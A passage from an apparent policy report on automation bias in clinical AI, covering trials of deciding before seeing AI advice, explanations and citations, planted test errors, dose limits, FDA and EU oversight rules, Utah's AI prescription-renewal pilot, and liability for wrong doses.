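With cognitive forcing, a doctor who reaches a decision before seeing the AI's can compare the two and knows to look more closely if they differ. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a study of decision support in depression care, notes that this approach can reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations, but that researchers have not explored how it would affect psychiatric decisions.

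Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, report two experiments on AI-assisted diagnosis, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the research by the lead author's university department, Columbia DBMI, participants deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. This was true even of physicians, and the effect was particularly strong when they saw the AI's written explanation first. The account does not give the size of the effect, and greater deference increases errors only when the AI is wrong.

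In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared physicians who saw AI advice before answering with physicians who saw it afterwards. They gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as medical databases and Google, then showed the AI their answers and decided whether to revise them. The AI could also compare its answers with the physician's and criticise each diagnosis. The researchers reminded all the physicians that the AI could make mistakes.

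| Source of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's advice first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the average first-answer score of the 43 physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice. The difference of about 3 points between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient.

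This does not show that cognitive forcing fails to catch errors, because the researchers planted none. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than physicians without it, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The trial is better evidence that deciding first can lower scores when the advice is mostly good. Some scores still fell because of the advice. When the 43 physicians could revise their answers after seeing the AI's, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

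Deciding first also took longer (688 seconds per case compared with 631), but the difference was not statistically significant. Six physicians in that group did not always follow the procedure. When Everett and colleagues left out their cases, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. An extra minute or so is a much greater burden for a routine prescription than for a difficult diagnosis.

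The trial also revealed a problem specific to language models. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it did not always do so. In a sample of its analyses, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases in the group where it had seen them, compared with 3% in the group where it had not. When a doctor asks a language model to check an intended dose, the answer may likewise depend partly on that dose. Software could avoid this by recording the doctor's decision but hiding it from the model until the model has produced its own.

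Agreement can mislead a doctor even when the AI has not seen the doctor's answer. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on voice assistants for self-diagnosis, describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, which the researchers call "false confirmation". Time pressure weakened the effect. Comparing two answers cannot expose an error that both contain, and the agreement may make the pathologist more confident.

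Agarwal and colleagues found a related mistake among radiologists, who treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. Both may depend on the same image, so a blurred or unusual scan can cause both the radiologist and the AI to err, just as a wrong weight in a patient's record can cause errors by both a prescriber and dosing software.

Doctors who decide first can also be persuaded to change a right answer. The dermatology physicians who used CORA had all recorded an answer before seeing its advice, yet when the advice was wrong, they dropped about 35% of their right answers. Deciding first still probably helps doctors tell right advice from wrong, because a disagreement gives them reason to doubt a particular case rather than every case. To confirm this, researchers would have to compare how often doctors accept right and wrong advice when they decide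 before seeing it and when they see it first.

Requiring clinicians to give their own answer before seeing the software's may be more burdensome for dosing than for diagnosis, because many dosing tools exist to save the prescriber a calculation. A prescriber who has to choose a dose first loses much of that benefit, and may enter a rough guess just to reveal the software's dose. Hospitals could limit the requirement to drugs such as insulin, where a wrong dose is especially dangerous, and ask only for an approximate range, which would still expose a tenfold error.

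### Explanations, displayed confidence and citations

An explanation of an AI's advice should let a clinician check the reasoning as well as the conclusion. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma significantly more accurately when they saw explanations than when they saw only the AI's predictions. The gain did not depend on their experience. But the gain is an average over all the cases, so the dermatologists may have become better at rejecting wrong predictions or just more willing to accept right ones.

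*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Greater trust is useful if they had trusted an accurate system too little, but it also makes them less likely to reject a wrong prediction.

Incorrect explanations can also persuade clinicians. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe research by Umerenkov's team in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations that showed the model was biased did not restore clinicians' accuracy. In the intensive care simulation, doctors did not look at explanations significantly more when a dose was unsafe.

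The effect of written explanations depends on what the reader already knows. Columbia DBMI reports that they improved lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, lay people would benefit overall only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong, even with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

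Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they know, while for less experienced people the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". This could also happen to experienced doctors outside their specialty. For example, a surgeon might accept a flawed dose recommendation because of an explanation that would help a kidney specialist find the flaw.

ISMP, drawing on Goddard's review, notes that too much detail on the screen can reduce users' attention and care, and so increase automation bias. A clinician who reads a paragraph of explanation for every dose has less time to look at the patient's kidney function. A one-sentence explanation giving the weight, kidney function and indication behind the dose might be more useful, since the clinician could check each against the record.

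Showing a tool's confidence in each recommendation can help clinicians decide which ones to check. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and shows high confidence in 820, of which 20 are wrong. A clinician who checks only the other 180 could catch 80 of the 100 errors with less than a fifth of the work of checking everything, but would leave the other 20 errors unchecked. If the tool showed high confidence in most of its wrong recommendations, the clinician would be better off without seeing its confidence.

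The confidence figure therefore has to match the tool's accuracy for each type of patient the hospital treats. A tool might be right in 95% of all the cases where it reports 95% confidence, but in only 70% of those where the patient has failing kidneys.

Citations present the same difficulty. They are a useful sign of accuracy, since Chanda and colleagues' system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. But a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer made physicians much less likely to resist it. Software might reduce this risk by showing the exact sentence that gives the dose, along with the condition and age group it applies to, so that a prescriber could see when a genuine guideline concerned a different kind of patient.

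### Warnings, training and practice with failures

A warning that AI can be wrong takes almost no effort to add, but it gives clinicians no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. If it works at all, it should mainly make them more sceptical of AI advice in general. It may have little effect on behaviour, since the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment often skipped the drug reference despite an instruction to check every alert. Everett and colleagues gave their reminder to both groups, so their trial cannot measure its effect.

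General training in AI can also teach doctors where a model tends to fail. For example, a doctor who knows that a model was trained on few children's records has a reason to check its doses for children. But the doctors in the first Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse with flawed advice. Similarly, the trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial still did better with the nudge. Neither trial measured the benefit of the training itself.

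*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then practised on a web application with a built-in AI chatbot. These students know little medicine, so they may learn that a chatbot can be wrong before they can recognise when it is.

ISMP recommends letting trainees experience failures of the technology they will use. Its examples include a missing alert for an important problem, a screen that conflicts with a correct handwritten entry, and a body surface area miscalculated because someone entered the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. Trainees who have seen these failures in training may recognise them at work. ISMP bases this advice on Goddard's review and says only that such training can help.

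Practice with specific failures is more likely to improve judgment than a general warning. The clinicians who treated the toddler in Bokser's case might have questioned her recorded weight if they had recently missed the same mix-up of pounds and kilograms in training. Such training would be less useful for a learned model whose failures nobody has yet identified. It might also teach clinicians to find only the errors they had practised, or make them distrust correct doses that looked similar.

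A trial could separate these effects by training one group on examples of the software failing and another on examples of it working correctly. Both groups would then review doses that included errors the first group had practised on, unfamiliar errors, and correct but unusual doses. If failure training improved judgment, the first group would catch more errors without rejecting more correct doses. Repeating the test six months later would show whether the benefit lasted.

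### Planted test errors at work

Planting occasional errors in everyday work would extend failure training beyond the classroom. Airport security software does something similar: it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they found them. Hospital software would occasionally recommend a wrong dose, record whether the clinician rejected it and reveal the test immediately afterwards.

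The main purpose of planting errors would be to make errors less rare. A nurse who would otherwise meet a wrong dose about once every 100 shifts would get ten times as much practice at finding errors from one planted error every ten shifts. The 1993 flight simulation offers some support for this, because people monitored the automation better when its reliability kept changing.

Planting errors would also let a hospital measure the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians miss, which it cannot calculate from incident reports. If staff missed 20 of 100 planted errors, the hospital could estimate its miss rate for similar errors at 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. It would also need to record how often staff rejected correct doses, because otherwise it might reward a nurse who had started to question every recommendation.

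Medical researchers have planted errors many times to measure how clinicians respond to wrong advice, including in the prescribing, intensive care and diagnostic experiments. Those experiments used invented or past patients and did not test whether regularly planting errors keeps clinicians attentive in daily work. They do not show whether the method works on a ward or whether any hospital has tried it.

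A planted overdose could reach a patient. A hospital would need a separate barrier to stop every planted dose that the clinician accepted, and that barrier could fail. Putting invented patients into a pharmacist's review queue would be safer because no real patient could receive the drug, but pharmacists might learn to recognise the invented patients.

Staff might also begin to assume that any strange dose was a test. A nurse who saw ten planted errors for every real one would usually be right, and might reject a real error without reporting it. The nurse's patient would be safe, but the software fault could produce the same wrong dose for another patient. Telling nurses about each test as soon as they rejected the dose would help, because if no message appeared, they would know that the error was real and needed reporting.

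## Safeguards that do not rely on attention, and what regulators require

Nudges, training and planted errors are all meant to help clinicians notice wrong advice more often. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue against relying so heavily on human oversight, because people are prone to error and their vigilance is unreliable. They suggest designs that would make vigilance more effective, and do not propose removing the clinician.

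*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes two proposals by the legal scholar Nicholson Price. Hospitals and regulators would for now give clinicians clear, limited roles in overseeing AI, and would eventually evaluate AI systems as independent tools that work without constant oversight.

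Removing the clinician would also remove information about the patient that the software often lacks. Adam Hart saw a dialysis catheter, which meant the standard sepsis treatment would be dangerous, and checking the alert would not have revealed this. People are probably better at supplying facts like this than at watching for a rare error in a number. A hospital could leave most of the arithmetic to automatic limits and ask the clinician about the patient, for instance whether anything has affected the kidneys since the last blood test.

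### Dose limits and what they miss

Unlike a hard limit, a soft warning lets the prescriber or nurse continue, sometimes after giving a reason. Ordering systems and infusion pumps use both. The limit can be a fixed amount for each drug or vary with the patient's weight or kidney function.

In an invented example, a 20 kg child needs 10 mg/kg of a drug, or 200 mg. Severe infections sometimes require 25 mg/kg. The hospital therefore sets a soft warning above 15 mg/kg (300 mg for this child) and a hard limit above 30 mg/kg (600 mg).

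| Dose ordered | Reason | Software's response |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mg | Correct dose | None |
| 400 mg | Twofold error | Soft warning |
| 500 mg | Correct dose for a severe infection | Soft warning |
| 2,000 mg | Tenfold error | Blocked |

The hard limit stops the tenfold error no matter how tired the prescriber is. It misses the twofold error because 400 mg is within the range that some children need. Lowering the limit to 350 mg would stop the twofold error but also block the correct treatment of a severe infection. The soft warning appears in both cases, so the result again depends on whether the prescriber reads it.

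A wrong weight can make both limits fail. If someone records the child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kg, the software calculates a dose of 440 mg. The soft warning moves up to 660 mg and the hard limit to 1,320 mg, so the child receives 2.2 times the correct dose without any alert. Ranges based on kidney function fail similarly when the last blood test is out of date. Checking the recorded weight against the child's age, as Bokser recommended after the toddler's overdose, would help.

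Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a near-hard stop in a randomised trial, reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert appeared when a prescriber combined the blood thinner warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the Garcia overdose. Prescribers dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under usual practice. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. The trial tested a drug-interaction alert, but a hard dose limit could also delay treatment for a patient who needs an unusual dose.

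Staff can also bypass dose limits. Many infusion pumps let a nurse enter a rate without selecting the drug from the pump's library, so the drug's limits do not apply. In *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients* (2005), Rothschild and colleagues found no measurable reduction in serious medication errors when the pumps' decision support was on, and nurses often bypassed the library. A hospital that counts how many of its pumps have dose limits may therefore overestimate how many infusions those limits protect.

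### Independent checks, restricted models and monitoring

An independent second check can catch a twofold error that the limits miss. In the example, a pharmacist could weigh the child again and calculate 200 mg before seeing the order. The software would then compare the two doses and hold the order for 440 mg until someone explained the difference. If the pharmacist used the recorded 44 kg instead, both calculations would give 440 mg and the check would miss the error. This check takes more time than a limit, so it makes most sense for drugs with a narrow margin between a useful dose and a dangerous one.

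Engineers can also restrict what a learned model may recommend, either by adding a separate filter that withholds any dose outside a permitted range or by training the model to avoid certain actions. Festor, Jia and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with constraints against the hazardous decisions they had defined for sepsis, and the new version was safer on past patients' data without performing worse overall. A filter blocks every dose outside its range, whereas training only makes hazardous doses less likely. Both methods require someone to have anticipated the hazard. A filter also needs a safe fallback when it rejects a dose, because the model's second choice may be little better.

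Monitoring after deployment can reveal hazards that nobody anticipated. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) reports on a medical AI summit organised by the journal JAMA. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), it calls for measurement frameworks similar to those for drug surveillance. These could show, for example, that a model's doses had become less accurate after a hospital changed its laboratory equipment. Monitoring cannot protect the first patients affected, and it needs data beyond clinicians' own incident reports.

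### US rules on decision support

In the United States, a great deal depends on whether software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support from device regulation in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version of this non-binding guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

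1. It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous glucose trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA discussed automation bias under the third criterion and considered it more likely when software gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. The law firm Sidley objected in *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good. In 2026 the FDA moved automation bias to the fourth criterion (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The agency also says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when software gives a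 single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will decide whether only one option was clinically appropriate.

The FDA's position on urgent decisions is less clear. According to National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the language that automatically excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, but left it in at least one place. It also added urgency and the level of automation to the factors it considers under the fourth criterion. In one FDA example, software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk can escape enforcement, but it remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*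 (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

A tool that calculated vasopressor doses from a continuous blood pressure trace would fail the first criterion and remain a device. If it used only occasional readings, it might meet that criterion, but the urgency of the decision would count against it under the fourth. The FDA's examples of tools it would not regulate include software that recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

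The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, not what they actually do. A dosing tool could meet it with a clear explanation that hardly anyone reads, or with citations that mislead physicians, as some of CORA's did. Evidence from clinicians who had used the tool when some of its doses were wrong would better show whether they can review it.

Clinicians may also get less information about how a tool works. HTI-5, a rule the US health department proposed in December 2025 and left open for comment into 2026, would remove "model card" requirements from the department's certification of health record software. The cards are meant to tell users how a predictive tool was developed and tested. A prescriber would seldom read them during a shift, but a hospital pharmacist choosing a dosing tool could use them to check whether it had been tested on patients with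 kidney disease.

### The EU's requirement for human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers explicitly to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of this bias, disregard their output and stop them. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

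A manufacturer might try to meet Article 14's duty on automation bias with only a general on-screen warning. The power to disregard or stop the system is more useful, but only to someone who has already noticed a problem. Article 14 therefore still relies on the user's attention, although it makes developers partly responsible for supporting that attention.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether AI can eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor checking each one first. In January 2026, the state launched a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose software questions patients and decides whether to renew a drug they already take. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to another 12.

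The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The software compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a network that shares prescription data, and refers the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a drug or change a dose. It covers about 190 drugs, none of which are controlled substances or injectables. Patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician's review.

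Human checking decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check than the agreement requires. The pilot was still in its first phase in October 2026, when *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, an article on the Hungarian news site Origo, reported that a doctor had to approve every renewal.

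These restrictions rule out many dosing errors. The software can only repeat the existing dose, so it should not be able to turn 10 mg into 100 mg. The remaining danger is that a dose that was right last year is now too high. The office acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a Surescripts record may not show declining kidney function, abnormal laboratory results or a dose change during a recent hospital stay. The patient may not know about these either, so more careful questioning cannot fully replace the medical record.

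The memorandum nevertheless recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit. It argues that many ordinary renewals involve little review, that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a prescriber's approval, and that a strict requirement would exclude people who have no regular doctor. It also cites an estimate linking missed medicines to about 125,000 US deaths a year, though that figure doesn't show how many deaths faster renewals would prevent.

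The office's argument about the drug list is weaker. It says the list already excludes the drugs for which medical records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, which the memorandum cites as an example of why kidney tests matter. The office also proposes requiring laboratory results for several drugs on the list, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. For the blood thinners, it also wants questions about bleeding before each refill and a physician visit at about day 90.

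The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension on 20 April. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment. The state refused the next day because a physician was reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That answers the objection only for the first phase, because in later phases a patient could take the drug before any physician saw the case.

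Michelle Mello of Stanford raised other concerns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She noted that the system launched with little evidence about it and no plan for independent evaluation, and that patients might lose a reason to see their doctor. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

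### What the early results can show

The state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

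Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, about 22 of which neither physician would approve. Those 22 would not necessarily be harmful, since the physicians may only have wanted a recent blood test. But the 97% approval rate overstates how often physicians agreed with the AI, because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with it, so the second review could only add approvals.

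Automation bias could also have inflated the 91%. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations along with the information it had gathered. If they tended to accept the recommendations without much checking, agreement would be high even if some renewals were unsafe. The independent evaluation could test this by having physicians decide from the patient's full record before seeing the AI's recommendation.

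The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, updated about three months after launch, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. This evidence is encouraging but limited, partly because physicians had to authorise every prescription. Even if there were no dangerous recommendations among 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

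Rare errors would be harder to find in the third phase. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and 10 of them are dangerous. A random 5% sample would miss all 10 about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them about 35% of the time. Sampling more heavily from cases involving older patients or riskier drugs would find more errors for the same effort.

The system may also change after physicians have tested it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That would help patients whose referrals were unnecessary, but the system might also approve some cases that physicians thought it was right to refer. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor can make large changes to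 an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. After a major software change, the system should probably return to the first phase.

Utah kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In October, the state also began letting another company's AI prescribe eight topical acne medicines to new patients. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Acne creams carry much less risk than blood thinners, so good results with them would be weak evidence that physicians can safely review fewer renewals of riskier drugs.

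### Liability for a wrong dose

When a clinician accepts a wrong dose recommended by AI and the patient is injured, a malpractice court will generally ask whether a reasonably careful clinician would have accepted it. Following the software's recommendation is not a defence in itself. The hospital may be liable for its employee's mistake or for using the tool badly, and the developer may be liable for a defective product. The details vary between countries and states. Contracts can also move the cost from the developer to the hospital, which Raj Ratwani says often happens with health record software.

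Liability gives clinicians a reason to check the software's output, but it can also push them to accept it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a doctor who believes a thyroid nodule is harmless although the AI has flagged it as probable cancer. To override the AI, the doctor must document the reasons, reassure the patient, and risk a lawsuit if the AI was right. A doctor who doubts a recommended dose could face the same choice. If only overrides require a written explanation, accepting the dose is less work and may seem easier to defend in court, even when the doctor's judgment is better.

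Utah's agreement reduces one of these pressures. The state's licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, if the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. This seems fair, since the clinician may never have seen the case, but it also removes a reason for the clinician to ask how well the system works. Injured patients keep their right to sue.

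Doctronic had tried to limit what such patients could recover. Its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation to the medical board, lists changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. With less human review, the company needs a stronger incentive to prevent errors, because it can correct a fault for every patient at once, while a physician can catch it only in the cases they see.
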